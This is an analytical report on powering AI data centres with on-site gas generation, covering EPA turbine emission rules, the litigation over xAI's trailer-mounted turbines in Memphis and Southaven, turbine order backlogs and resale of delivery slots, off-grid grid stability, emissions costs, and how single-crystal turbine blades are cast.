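|---|---|---|
| Large (above about 80 MW) | 5 parts per million | 9 or 25, depending on efficiency |
| Medium (about 5 to 80 MW) | 15 | 25 |
| Small (below about 5 MW) | 25 | 25 |

Only the 5 ppm limit requires selective catalytic reduction, which injects ammonia into the exhaust and passes the mixture over a catalyst that turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Most of the aeroderivative and industrial turbines at data centres are medium-sized, so the standard itself does not require them to have this equipment.

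Permit thresholds are often stricter. By the usual engineering conversion, a turbine with 32% efficiency that emits NOx at 15 ppm produces about 0.27 g per kWh. At that rate, a 250 MW plant running all year could emit about 640 tons, so it would need catalytic reduction anyway to stay below 250 tons.

The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Weakens New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion and Gas Turbines* notes that the Biden administration had recommended catalytic reduction much more widely than the final rule does. EPA expects the rule to cut nitrogen oxides by at most 296 tons a year nationwide by 2032.

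The rule also creates a class for temporary turbines of up to about 80 MW, with a limit of 25 ppm and lighter monitoring. If a turbine stays longer than 24 months, EPA treats it as never having been temporary, and the owner can't restart the 24 months by replacing it with another. EPA exempts portable turbines that the law regulates as nonroad engines, a category meant for movable machinery. Holbrook and colleagues say only piston engines can use this route, because any turbine that burns at least 10 million Btu an hour, or roughly 1 MW of output, falls under the stationary standard. EPA (2026) corrected technical and typographical errors in the rule in mid-2026, so developers should check the corrected text.

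### Memphis: turbines before permits

xAI's two computing sites around Memphis have become the main test of whether a developer can run trailer-mounted turbines without an air permit. At Colossus 1, the company started turbines in 2024 under a local exemption that lasted 364 days. In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, gave notice that it intended to sue. xAI had applied for a permit for 15 turbines, but the Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit that represents the NAACP, counted as many as 35, according to The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company*. xAI replied that the turbines would have equipment to cut emissions, and pointed to the jobs and taxes it was bringing to the city.

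The county health department granted the permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, and xAI removed the others. The NAACP and the group Young, Gifted & Green appealed, arguing that the temporary turbines had been illegal and that the department should have delayed the permit. On 15 December the county's air pollution board sided with xAI by six votes to one, according to the Tri-State Defender. Lawyers for xAI and the department both said the law on temporary turbines was unclear, but the department's lawyer said the EPA had told the department that such turbines needed no permit.

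### Southaven: a power plant across the state line

xAI put the Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee, a few hundred metres north of the border, and its power plant in Southaven, Mississippi. An xAI affiliate, MZX Tech, bought the Southaven site, formerly owned by Duke Energy, in July 2025. This put the plant's air permit outside the jurisdiction of the county that had handled Colossus 1.

That month the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality wrote that it understood the turbines would be "mobile" and "temporary" because each would stay on a flatbed trailer. The department let them run for up to 12 months without an air permit. xAI began with 18 turbines that summer, according to DeSoto County News. The company had 27 by December and later 69.

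The NAACP estimated that the first 27 could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the 250-ton threshold. Running all year at their combined capacity of 495 MW, they would emit about 0.36 g per kWh, more than three times the rate in the 250 MW example.

xAI also applied for a permit for a permanent plant of 41 turbines and 1.2 GW to replace the temporary ones. Everyone who spoke at a public hearing in Southaven in February opposed it. Residents complained of pollution, of a constant drone that disturbed their sleep, and of a company they couldn't reach. On 10 March 2026 the state's Permit Board approved the plant unanimously, according to Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi Permit Board Grants xAI’s Request for 41 Southaven Gas Turbines*. The permit requires emission controls and air modelling. A company representative, Brent Mayo, said it "goes above and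 beyond what is required by law".

The NAACP and two local groups appealed the permit on 9 April (Southern Environmental Law Center, *Groups appeal air permit for xAI's personal power plant in North Mississippi*, 2026). The Permit Board heard two days of testimony in November and upheld its earlier decision (Ireland, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*, 2026).

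### The lawsuit over the temporary turbines

On 14 April the NAACP also sued xAI and MZX Tech in federal court over the turbines already running. The NAACP argues that federal rules treat a turbine as stationary even if the owner mounts it on a vehicle for portability, so Mississippi had no power to exempt the turbines as mobile. It argues that xAI therefore needed a major-source permit and the best available controls before it built anything, because the plant could emit more than 250 tons a year. The NAACP asked the court to stop the turbines until xAI has permits, and to impose penalties for each day of violation. In May it asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop them while the case continues.

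xAI argued that the turbines were mobile, that the NAACP could not sue on its members' behalf, and that private lawsuits to enforce the Clean Air Act are unconstitutional because only the executive branch can enforce federal law. In June the Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) asked the court to end the case. The government claimed a right to dismiss private suits of this kind, and said this one threatened the power supply of AI that supports military operations. The Pentagon uses a version of Grok, xAI's chatbot. EPA joined the motion in July.

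US District Judge Debra Brown refused the government's request on 19 October. She let the government join the case but found nothing in the Clean Air Act that lets it end a private suit on its own, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* reported that she also wrote that the national security concerns were not relevant.

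On 30 October she rejected all three of xAI's arguments and held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's federally approved air plan, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). The ruling removes xAI's main defence for now, but it does not decide the case or require any turbines to be switched off. The state regulator responded that it is not a party to the case or bound by the order, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*.

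As of the latest reports, the judge had not ruled on the injunction. On 30 November the government asked her for permission to appeal her refusal to dismiss the NAACP's pollution suit against xAI (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*).

The temporary turbines may be gone before the litigation ends. In July the company agreed with the state to remove all 69 by 2027 (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). But the permanent turbines are late, so the state let some of the temporary ones run for five more months (Mississippi Today, 2026, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*). If the later machines average 18 MW, like the first 27, all 69 can produce about 1.3 GW. That is half of what Colossus 2 would need to run Musk's planned 1.21 million GPUs, so an injunction could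 still take away much of the company's computing capacity.

Fines are a much weaker deterrent. In a separate dispute, Mississippi is fining the company up to $25,000 a day for starting construction in Southaven without water permits. The company told investors the total could reach $6.1 million. At the rent Anthropic pays SpaceX, 100 MW of running compute earns about $9 million a day.

The rulings matter to other developers because many use trailer-mounted turbines as bridge power. *Court Rejects Government’s Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, predicts appeals with substantial implications for other data centres. Until a higher court decides, buyers of power from unpermitted turbines risk losing it to a court order.

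### Gas contracts and pipelines

A pipeline beside the site does not guarantee fuel. Under a firm contract, the pipeline company reserves space to deliver up to a set quantity of gas each day to a named point. Interruptible service is cheaper, but the company can cut it when the pipe is full, often in cold weather. An off-grid site then has no other source of power.

The contracted volume shows how much of an announced plant is backed by fuel. One million cubic feet of gas a day runs about 5 MW of engines. Holbrook and colleagues found that the pipeline company Energy Transfer had contracted 150 million cubic feet a day to a campus called Nexus Hubbard:

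150 million cubic feet a day × 5 MW per million = 750 MW.

The campus's pending air permit covers 5,230 MW, about seven times the 750 MW that its contracted gas can supply. Even if a third of those machines were spares, the rest would need nearly five times the contracted gas. The owner may sign more gas contracts later, or it may have requested a large permit in case it decides to build more. For now, an outsider can count on 750 MW, which also matches the engines on order. At the same rate of gas use, a 1 GW site drawing 1,200 MW would need about 240 million cubic feet a day.

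A developer without a pipeline can bring in compressed gas by truck, and some power suppliers do this while they wait for permanent lines. Trucking suits small first phases, but a 1 GW site would need about 600 deliveries a day if each trailer holds 0.4 million cubic feet.

The approval a new pipeline needs depends on whether it crosses a state border. FERC's review of an interstate line can take many months, as at Project Jupiter. In Louisiana, a 13.2-mile line to the utility plants that will serve Meta's Hyperion campus should enter service 19 months after its federal filing in July 2026.

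For a pipeline that stays within Texas, the developer deals mainly with the state's Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas, but may still need federal permits for river crossings. Crusoe filed to build its own pipeline to the Abilene plant. Another Texas developer, Trailblazer Infrastructure, has budgeted $120 million for a 31-mile extension, or about $4 million a mile. That is a small sum compared with the $5 billion cost of a power plant, so time and land rights matter more than the pipeline's cost. The owner of a private pipeline in Texas cannot force landowners to sell, so a single refusal can force a change of route.

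The plant also needs a backup in case a pipe or compressor breaks. Its owner can pay for a second independent pipeline, store liquefied gas on site, or buy machines that also burn another fuel.

### Keeping an off-grid plant stable

The GPUs in a large training run compute together, then pause together to exchange results, so the power draw of the whole cluster rises and falls at once. This caused the rapid swings of 10 to 20 MW at Colossus 1.

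A generator can't change its fuel supply that quickly, so the energy for a sudden rise comes from its spinning parts, which slow down. How much they slow depends on the energy stored in everything spinning on the network, known as inertia. Suppose an off-grid site runs 300 MW of turbines whose rotors hold three seconds' worth of full output, or 900 megajoules. If demand jumps by 20 MW and stays there, the frequency starts to fall at

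(20 MW × 60 Hz) ÷ (2 × 900 MJ) ≈ 0.67 Hz a second.

After one second the site would be at 59.3 Hz, a large drop for equipment designed to run at 60 Hz. On a public grid with a thousand times as much spinning generating equipment, the same jump in load would barely change the frequency.

Load swings several times a second barely change the electrical frequency because the load reverses so quickly, but each reversal twists the shaft between turbine and generator. If the swings match the shaft's natural frequency, the twisting builds up and shortens the shaft's life.

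The swings can also raise pollution. Modern low-emission burners work properly only above about half of a turbine's full load, or 35% with upgrades. Below that, emissions of nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide jump, so the developer has to account for the minimum load in its permit application.

Batteries solve most of these problems by charging when the chips pause and discharging when they start again, so the generators carry a nearly constant load. This takes little energy, since 20 MW for a tenth of a second is about half a kilowatt-hour, so the main requirement is how much power the batteries can deliver at once. They can also cover the minutes after a generator fails. Replacing a 34 MW turbine for ten minutes takes about 5.7 MWh.

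Some developers use spinning machines instead of batteries, or alongside them. A flywheel stores energy in a heavy rotor and releases it over seconds. A synchronous condenser is a generator that spins without an engine, so it burns no fuel. It adds inertia and helps with short circuits, which are harder to handle without the grid.

When a cable fails, current surges through the fault, and a circuit breaker detects the surge and disconnects the cable. The public grid normally supplies most of that current, but an off-grid site has to supply all of it. For example, a cable might carry 1,000 amps at full load and have a breaker that trips at 3,000. Engines and turbines can push five to ten times their normal current into a fault, which would trip the breaker. Batteries, solar panels and fuel cells feed the site through power electronics that limit the current to between 1.2 and 2 times normal.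 A fault that draws 2,000 amps may not trip the breaker, and the cable can overheat or catch fire.

A site that runs only on solar panels, batteries or fuel cells needs synchronous condensers or a different method of detecting faults. Fuel cells also need help with sudden changes in load, so Bloom pairs its cells with supercapacitors, which store a little energy and release it very quickly. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that Project Jupiter would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, while the largest existing installation has 58 MW. Their estimate relies on industry contacts because Bloom has not published the ratio of supercapacitors to fuel cells.

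### Finding people to build and run it

Building a power plant takes fewer workers than building a data centre, but some of the skills are scarce. Large combined-cycle plants have needed about half a worker per megawatt at the peak of construction, so the plant for a gigawatt campus might need 500, a fifth to a quarter of the campus's total workforce. The shortage of boilermakers will probably get worse, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the occupation to shrink. SemiAnalysis expects data centre construction to be 288,000 workers short in 2027.

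Developers can reduce the need for on-site labour by doing more of the work in factories. SemiAnalysis estimates that prefabricated mechanical and electrical units cut on-site labour by 63% and licensed electricians' on-site hours by 85%. Bloom installs and services most of its own fuel cells, so its customers don't have to hire for skills that few contractors have.

### Health and climate costs

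Gas plants release nitrogen oxides, which aggravate lung disease; fine particles, which contribute to heart and lung disease; and formaldehyde, which causes cancer. The Southaven plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, published by Earthjustice, one of the groups suing xAI. The NAACP now says the enlarged plant could emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, 400 tons of fine particles and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year. These figures assume every turbine runs at full output all year, so actual emissions should be lower.

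The only independent check is a satellite estimate. Myers (2026) reported in *Study* that researchers using a NASA instrument put nitrogen oxides from Southaven since February 2026 at about 19 times the level the state permit anticipates. The permit covers the permanent plant, with its emission controls, but temporary turbines supplied much of the power, so the figure probably reflects their high emissions rather than a breach of the permit. Nobody has published a dollar cost for the harm to neighbours, and EPA declined to put a value on the health benefits of its January turbine rule.

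The permanent plant would emit more than 6.4 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to Ground News' *State Approves xAI for More Gas Turbines* (2026). Turbines totaling 1.2 GW would emit that much if they ran nonstop at about 33% efficiency, so the figure is a maximum.

The largest climate estimate covers all 97 GW of planned plants in Cleanview's count. AFP reported in Hürriyet Daily News that they would "easily top" 200 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, as much as 46 million petrol cars emit. Actual emissions will depend on how many plants get built, how efficient they are and how often they run.

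The permit figures for OpenAI's engines in Shackelford County, about 940 pounds of greenhouse gases per MWh, give a rough estimate of total emissions. At that rate, all 97 GW of planned equipment running nonstop would emit about 360 million metric tons a year. But sites typically own more generators than they use, and running the fleet at an average of about 80% of capacity would emit about 290 million. Developers would have to build about 70% of the fleet to reach 200 million. That is possible, since the 75 GW already on order would emit about 220 million at 80% of capacity. But only about 2 GW was running in August 2026, so it is too strong to say that emissions could "easily" reach 200 million tons.

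Most of these emissions would occur even if new gas plants on the grid supplied the data centres' electricity. A large combined-cycle plant burns about 19% less gas per kWh than an engine and 39% less than a small turbine, so of 200 million tons from engines, only about 37 million would result from generating on site. The share is larger if the grid would have supplied the power from wind, solar or nuclear plants, or if the data centre would not have opened without its own plant. None of these figures includes methane that leaks from wells and pipelines.

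Under President Biden, US agencies valued the damage from a metric ton of carbon dioxide at $51, and EPA raised the figure to $190 in 2023. At those values, 200 million tons a year would cause $10 billion to $38 billion in damage. For an engine plant, the damage is $22 to $81 per MWh, on top of the $86 the developer pays to generate the electricity. A developer earning what SpaceX charges for compute could pay the higher figure and still make a large profit, but no federal rule requires it to pay for the damage.

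## Why turbines take years to get and how developers buy earlier delivery

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines. By late 2026 all three had sold several years of production in advance, and a developer that placed an ordinary order could expect delivery in 2030 or later. Developers that can't wait take over someone else's order, or buy or rent turbines that already exist.

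### What the order books contain

A customer can sign a firm order to buy particular machines or a slot reservation, which holds a place in the production schedule until the customer is ready to order. Makers report these commitments differently. GE Vernova had 122 GW under contract at the end of September (GE Vernova, 2026), almost twice the 62 GW of a year earlier (GE Vernova, 2025). Both totals include reservations. In June, the total of 116 GW consisted of 53 GW of firm orders and 63 GW of reservations, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026).

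Siemens Energy counts only firm orders in its backlog. It booked 15 GW and shipped 6 GW in the three months to June, which brought the backlog to 69 GW, according to *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026). With reservations, the company expected to reach 90 to 100 GW by the end of September, according to S&P Global. Siemens Energy had more gigawatts of firm orders than GE Vernova, but its queue looks much shorter in press accounts, which often compare its 69 GW with GE Vernova's 116 GW, a figure that includes reservations.

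*Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) gives Mitsubishi's figure as 32 GW in one place and 35 GW in another, up from 23 GW in 2025.

Dividing the queue by yearly output gives a rough waiting time:

wait = gigawatts under contract ÷ gigawatts built a year

| | GE Vernova | Siemens Energy | Mitsubishi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm orders, June 2026 | 53 GW | 69 GW | 32 or 35 GW |
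| Firm orders and reservations, September 2026 | 122 GW | 90–100 GW (forecast) | No public figure found |
| Yearly output, 2026 | 20 GW (target rate) | 15–16 GW | No public figure found |
| Wait, firm orders only | 2.7 years | 4.5 years | – |
| Wait, with reservations | 6.1 years | About 6 years | – |
| Planned expansion | 24 GW in 2028, 30 GW in 2030 | Capacity for 15 more medium-sized turbines | Twice the 2024 level by fiscal 2030 |

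The estimated wait depends heavily on the output figure used. GE Vernova planned to reach 20 GW a year in the third quarter of 2026, but it shipped only 3 GW in the second, a rate of 12 GW a year. At that rate, its queue would take ten years to clear. Siemens Energy tells customers to expect a wait of about three years. Dividing its firm orders by the June quarter's shipments gives the same figure, but shipments that quarter were much higher than its full-year forecast implies.

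Dividing by today's output also leaves out the planned expansion. The next table starts counting GE Vernova's output in October 2026 and uses midpoints between the company's targets for 2027 and 2029.

| Period | Output (GW) | Running total (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2026 | 5 | 5 |
| 2027 | 22 | 27 |
| 2028 | 24 | 51 |
| 2029 | 27 | 78 |
| 2030 | 30 | 108 |
| 2031 | 30 | 138 |

The running total passes 122 GW around the middle of 2031, so the wait is a little under five years. This agrees with GE Vernova chief executive Scott Strazik's statement to investors in July that the company was "more than halfway" to filling 2031.

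Some earlier delivery slots remain open because customers reserve the year that suits their project. In early December Strazik said the company was selling slots for 2030 and 2031 and several for 2032, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* (2026), an automated news report. He expected the company to be sold out through 2032 by the end of 2027.

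He also expected to sign 15 to 20 GW of contracts in the fourth quarter of 2026. At an output of 30 GW a year, those contracts would fill six to eight months of production. A developer that delayed signing by three months could therefore get its turbines more than half a year later.

SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, has ordered just under 8 GW of turbines from GE Vernova for a single site in Ohio and has already paid more than half the contract price. If the whole order ships in 2028 and 2029, it will take up about 15% of GE Vernova's planned output for those years.

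Smaller turbines are no easier to get. Kawasaki Heavy Industries has orders for small and medium-sized machines for about the next five years, according to ITHome's *三菱重工* (2026), which summarizes interviews by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. In the same article, Takao Tsukui, who runs Mitsubishi Heavy's American business, said that slots for 2029 and 2030 were very tight and that contract prices had risen about 20% in a year. He blamed labour, materials, supply chains and interest rates. GE Vernova's new contracts cost 10% to 20% more than comparable ones at the end of 2025.

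### Why the makers expand slowly

Tsukui expected buyers to order more than 100 GW of gas turbines worldwide in 2026, for the second year running. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal* puts the industry's manufacturing capacity at 60 to 70 GW a year. If both figures are right, the queue grows by at least 30 GW a year, or about half a year's production.

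The cost of new equipment does not limit turbine makers' expansion. Mitsubishi plans to spend a little over ¥100 billion (about $635 million) to double its large-turbine capacity. The whole group expects to earn a profit of ¥440 billion this fiscal year, according to dpa-AFX's *Mitsubishi Heavy Industries H1 Profit Climbs, Lifts FY26 Outlook; Bust Stock Drops* (2026). GE Vernova is expanding mostly inside its existing factories, where it had installed about 325 new machines by June. Strazik expects to have about 80% of the equipment needed for 30 GW a year in place by the end of 2027, but each new machine takes six to twelve months to reach its planned output.

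Turbine makers worry more about idle factories and staff once the boom ends. GE's turbine shipments reached a record in 2001, and then orders collapsed. GE bought the power business of the French company Alstom in 2015, but demand for large turbines fell short of expectations, and in 2018 GE wrote off about $22 billion of goodwill in its power division. According to Turbomachinery Magazine, the industry had more capacity than it could use for much of the past decade.

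Siemens Energy had also written down the value of its aeroderivative turbine assets. dpa-AFX's *Siemens Energy Q4 Profit, Revenue Rise* (2026) reports that the company reversed those write-downs only in the quarter to September 2026. By then, buyers were waiting years for such machines.

Turbine makers still plan with a downturn in mind. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, wants to use the steady growth to avoid restructuring later, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *4,1 Milliarden* (2026). Hiroshi Nishio, Mitsubishi's finance chief, warned that doubling capacity did not mean the company was "immediately seeking to book twice as many orders as before". Moses Sutton, an analyst at BNP Paribas, thinks GE Vernova's expansion to 30 GW depends on whether it can firm up future orders.

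The makers are arguably too cautious. GE Vernova expects to hold at least 90 GW of firm orders at the end of 2027, so even if every reservation fell through, it would have three years of work at 30 GW a year. Bruch says other buyers have put off decisions because so much capacity went to American data centres, and some would probably return if the data centres dropped out. Turbines also earn servicing revenue for decades.

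Customers also carry part of the risk. Their advance payments and reservations helped raise Siemens Energy's yearly cash flow before tax from €4.7 billion to €8.8 billion, according to *Bir yılda 4,1 milyar Euro net kâr! Siemens Energy rekor kırdı* (2026).

But three years of orders is short compared with the time a factory operates, and scarcity is profitable for turbine makers. In October GE Vernova's board doubled the company's share buyback authorization to $20 billion, and Siemens Energy plans up to €9 billion of additional buybacks by 2030. A maker that wanted to expand faster would also need more cast blades and vanes, which only a few foundries can supply.

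### Taking over another company's order

OnePWR sold its 1.7 GW of Caterpillar orders to Anthropic in late September 2026 after failing to raise the money to pay for them. Anthropic did not buy OnePWR itself. The Financial Times first reported the $3.4 billion price, citing anonymous sources, and both companies declined to comment. The investment bank Piper Sandler partly confirmed the report by disclosing that it had advised OnePWR on a $3.4 billion sale to "a frontier AI lab", according to Cybernews' *SpaceX and Anthropic are turning to gas to power AI* (2026).

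Reports differ on whether the machines are turbines or engines, but they are almost certainly engines. Tom's Hardware calls them turbines in its headline and generators in its text. The confusion is understandable because Caterpillar makes piston engines under its own name and industrial turbines through a subsidiary, Solar Turbines. Legal 500 gives the most specific account, identifying them as Otto-cycle machines, which are piston engines. It also gives 1.7 GW as the size of each machine, but that must be the total, since the largest gas engines on the market produce about 20 MW.

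The distinction between turbines and engines affects how much time Anthropic saved. The six-year wait in the headline applies to large turbines, but in December 2025 the wait for a new engine was 15 to 24 months. Anthropic expects its machines within two years. If they arrive evenly over that period, the average wait will be 12 months, a year less than for a new order with a 24-month wait. The saving could be larger, because buyers have since moved from turbines to engines, which may have lengthened the wait for engines.

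At $2,000 per kW, Anthropic paid at most 18% more than a new engine cost in December 2025, assuming the $3.4 billion covers the balance due to Caterpillar on OnePWR's orders. The premium may be smaller, because the deal includes engineering and construction work. It would be much larger if Anthropic had to pay that balance separately, but that seems unlikely because the total is so close to the engines' market price.

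Either way, the engines would support about 1.1 GW of computing, which costs about $3 billion a month at the rent Anthropic pays SpaceX.

### Buying a released slot

Some buyers sign minimum-purchase agreements and pay deposits on turbines before they have a site or a project. Holbrook and colleagues see this mainly in the order books of GE Vernova and Siemens Energy. Buyers who find no use for their turbines, or whose projects fail, can sell their places in the queue. The new owner gets its turbines within about two years instead of about five.

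The clearest public price comes from a single deal. The buyer paid 16% more than the contract's fixed price for the turbines, and 46% more once all costs were counted. Suppose the fixed price was $1,850 per kW and the slot covered 100 MW:

| | Cost |
|---|---|
| Fixed price | $185 million |
| With the 16% premium | $215 million |
| With all costs | $270 million |

At SpaceX's price, a developer earns back the extra $85 million if the slot brings power forward by two weeks. With the usual spare capacity, 100 MW of turbines supports about 67 MW of IT power, which rents for about $180 million a month at that price. A company that rents out GPUs earns less, so it would need power about six weeks sooner.

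The 16% may reflect a rise in factory prices rather than a premium for speed. If the seller fixed its price in 2025, a new order from GE Vernova would now cost 10% to 20% more than that price. The buyer would then have paid roughly today's factory price for the turbines, and the premium for early delivery would be in the other 30 points. A buyer should ask what those 30 points cover and whether the maker will accept the transfer. It should also check that the model suits its site, because the first owner chose it for a different project or with no project in mind.

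Speculative orders also make the queue look longer than it is. If a fifth of GE Vernova's 122 GW queue belonged to buyers with no site, cancelling those orders would free about 24 GW, or roughly a year of production. Nobody outside the companies knows the real share. A developer that pays a high premium for a slot risks many speculators giving up theirs at the same time.

### Buying machines that already exist

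SpaceX went further and bought a generator company, APR Energy, in July 2026. APR owns a fleet of trailer-mounted gas and diesel generators that can together produce more than 1 GW, a little under 40% of what Colossus 2 would need to run all the chips Musk planned for December.

These machines need no delivery slot, but they still need fuel and permits. Some may be committed to other customers until their contracts end. Any of the trailer-mounted turbines that SpaceX moves to a data centre could raise the same legal question as those at Southaven. Diesel units also pollute more than gas ones, so they are a poor choice for continuous power.

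Retired jet engines are another source of turbines. ProEnergy, an American company, overhauls old airliner engines and fits them to generators. According to Holbrook and colleagues, it also has enough staff to build and run plants for its customers. SpaceX's AI business has installed eight converted General Electric jet engines in Mississippi, which can each produce up to 50 MW, or 400 MW in total.

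According to Tom's Hardware, the drawbacks of rebuilt engines are their maintenance needs, limited remaining life and questionable suitability for running continuously. An engine with 25,000 hours left would last just under three years running nonstop, or more than 12 years as a backup running 2,000 hours a year. Rebuilt engines therefore suit a site that expects a grid connection within a few years, but are a poor choice for an off-grid campus.

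### Renting power

A developer can also rent generators from a company that owns them. VoltaGrid has won several gigawatts of orders this way, and Solaris and Williams have signed large contracts too. These companies ordered generators before the developer needed them, so renting can get the developer power sooner than placing a new order. Renting also avoids the deposit, which has become expensive. According to Legal 500, which cites the energy writer Robert Bryce, Anthropic prefers renting to owning, and the OnePWR deal was an exception.

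Whether renting is cheaper depends mostly on how long the developer needs the machines. Suppose it needs bridge power for three years and could then sell a $2,000 per kW engine for half its price. It would lose

$1,000 ÷ 3 years ≈ $330 per kW a year,

before interest. A three-year rental for less than that would be the better deal, and the owner would carry the risk of a collapse in resale prices. But suppliers usually want long contracts, because their lenders do. A developer that signs for 15 years to cover a three-year gap has taken on most of the risk of ownership without getting the engine.

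### SpaceX's proposed plant in Texas

SpaceX has also proposed to build and run a gas-fired power plant and a "super-compute facility" in Texas for $24 billion. As of 5 December 2026, no regulator had approved the project, and the Brownsville City Commission had scheduled a public hearing for 9 December. SpaceX has not said how large the plant would be, how much computing it would support or when construction would start.

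An off-grid site costs about $20 million per megawatt of IT power without chips, so the $24 billion budget would pay for about 1.2 GW. If the budget includes chips, the cost is about $50 million per megawatt, and it would pay for about 0.5 GW. If SpaceX doesn't already have turbines for the site, it will have to join the same queue as other buyers or use turbines from its existing fleet.

### What these deals do to the total supply

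The OnePWR orders, the APR fleet and the eight converted jet engines total about 3.1 GW. Only the jet engines, at 0.4 GW, are clearly new generating capacity. Caterpillar would probably have built the OnePWR engines for another customer, and APR was already renting out generators.

A transfer can still let computing start sooner, because it moves turbines from a company that can't pay for them, or has no site, to one that is ready to use them. The next buyer in line then waits longer. Often that is another data centre, but it can also be a utility that needs a new plant to keep its region supplied. PJM's region is already short of firm capacity, and a turbine that goes to an off-grid site elsewhere does not reduce that shortage.

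The resale premium also does little to increase production. When a developer pays 46% extra for a slot, the extra money goes to the previous holder and to transfer costs, and the maker still builds the same turbine. Makers earn more from scarcity only by raising their own prices. GE Vernova's 10% to 20% increase is well below the premium that the one public resale suggests buyers will pay for faster delivery.

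These transfers also make it harder to forecast how much AI computing will have power. Anthropic's 1.7 GW was already in Caterpillar's order book before September, so a forecaster who adds the deal to a count of manufacturers' orders could count the same engines twice.

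## Making turbine parts and other generation equipment in-house

Adding generating capacity, rather than moving existing machines between sites, requires making more of whatever limits turbine production. Elon Musk and several analysts think the limit is the blades and vanes in a turbine's hot section, and SpaceX plans to cast its own.

### Why blades and vanes hold up turbines

Inside a gas turbine, hot gas passes through alternating rows of fixed vanes, which steer it, and blades, which it spins. Hotter gas yields more electricity from the same fuel, so designers run the gas hotter than the metal could survive on its own. The nickel alloys in the hottest rows melt at about 1,350°C, while the gas entering a modern large turbine is about 1,600°C. The parts survive because cooler air flows through channels inside them and out through small holes in their surface, and because a ceramic coating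 insulates them. Mint (2026) reported that SpaceX's parts would withstand 1,650°C to 1,980°C, which can only be the temperature of the gas.

A spinning blade also pulls on its root with a force of several tonnes. Under a steady load at high temperature, metal slowly stretches, which engineers call creep. Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals, or grains, and creep damage tends to start at the boundaries between them. A blade cast as a single crystal has no such boundaries, so it lasts longer at a given temperature. Only the hottest rows need single-crystal blades, so makers cast the cooler rows with ordinary grains or with long grains that run along the blade, which is easier.

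Sheila Kahyaoglu, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, counts four established manufacturers: Howmet Aerospace, Precision Castparts, Consolidated Precision Products and Doncasters, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Is Coming For A $10B Market, Says Jefferies*. Some engine makers, including Rolls-Royce, also cast part of their own supply. Jefferies estimates the 2025 market for aerospace and industrial turbine engine products at about $10 billion. SpaceX alone expected to spend $35 billion to $40 billion on capital projects in the last quarter of 2026, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* (2026).

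The foundries also have other customers. Airlines were short of jet engines before data centre developers started buying them to generate power, and turbines already in service need new blades at every major overhaul.

A batch of blades often takes 60 to 90 weeks (14 to 21 months), according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX starts in-house turbine blade manufacturing to boost gas-powered generator output*. That is much less than the wait for a new turbine. Mint reported that the specialised foundries had no free capacity until 2029 or 2030. These figures can both be right if established customers wait 60 to 90 weeks for orders within their contracts, while new customers wait until 2029 or 2030. In that case, the supply of blades limits how many turbines a maker can build each year, which causes the queue for turbines.

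### How a foundry makes a single-crystal blade

The process is a refinement of lost-wax casting, which sculptors have used for thousands of years.

1. **Core.** Workers mould a ceramic core in the shape of the blade's internal cooling channels and fire it in a kiln. The core is thin and brittle, and it must keep its shape while molten metal flows around it.
2. **Wax pattern.** They place the core in a metal die and inject wax around it. The wax has the blade's outer shape, made slightly too large because metal shrinks as it cools. They then attach several patterns to a wax tree that will become the channels for the metal.
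3. **Shell.** They dip the tree in ceramic slurry, coat it with ceramic grit and let it dry, and repeat this until the shell is strong enough to hold metal. Steam melts the wax out, and firing hardens the shell, with the core still held in place inside.
4. **Vacuum pour.** A furnace melts the alloy in a vacuum, because the aluminium in it would react with air. The metal runs into a preheated shell that stands on a water-cooled copper plate.
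5. **Slow withdrawal.** The furnace lowers the shell out of the hot zone at a few millimetres a minute, so the metal freezes from the bottom up. Many crystals start growing at the cold plate. A narrow spiral passage above it lets only one through, and that crystal grows to fill the whole blade.
6. **Core removal and heat treatment.** Workers break off the shell and dissolve the core with a hot caustic solution. They then heat the blade almost to its melting point to even out the alloy, and age it at a lower temperature to strengthen it.
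7. **Grain inspection.** Acid on the surface makes any stray crystal visible, and X-rays measure the direction in which the crystal grew. Other tests look for cracks, leftover core and walls that are too thin because the core shifted.
8. **Machining and coating.** Machines grind the root to fit the turbine disc, and lasers or electric sparks drill the cooling holes. The blade then gets a metal layer against corrosion and a ceramic one against heat.

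At 3 mm a minute, a 15 cm blade takes 50 minutes to withdraw and a 50 cm blade for a large power-station turbine takes almost three hours. Large blades are also harder to cast, because thick sections cool unevenly and defects have more room to form. Withdrawal is a small part of the 60 to 90 weeks. Much of the rest is spent waiting for dies and cores, for a place in the furnace, and for the next batch when too many parts fail.

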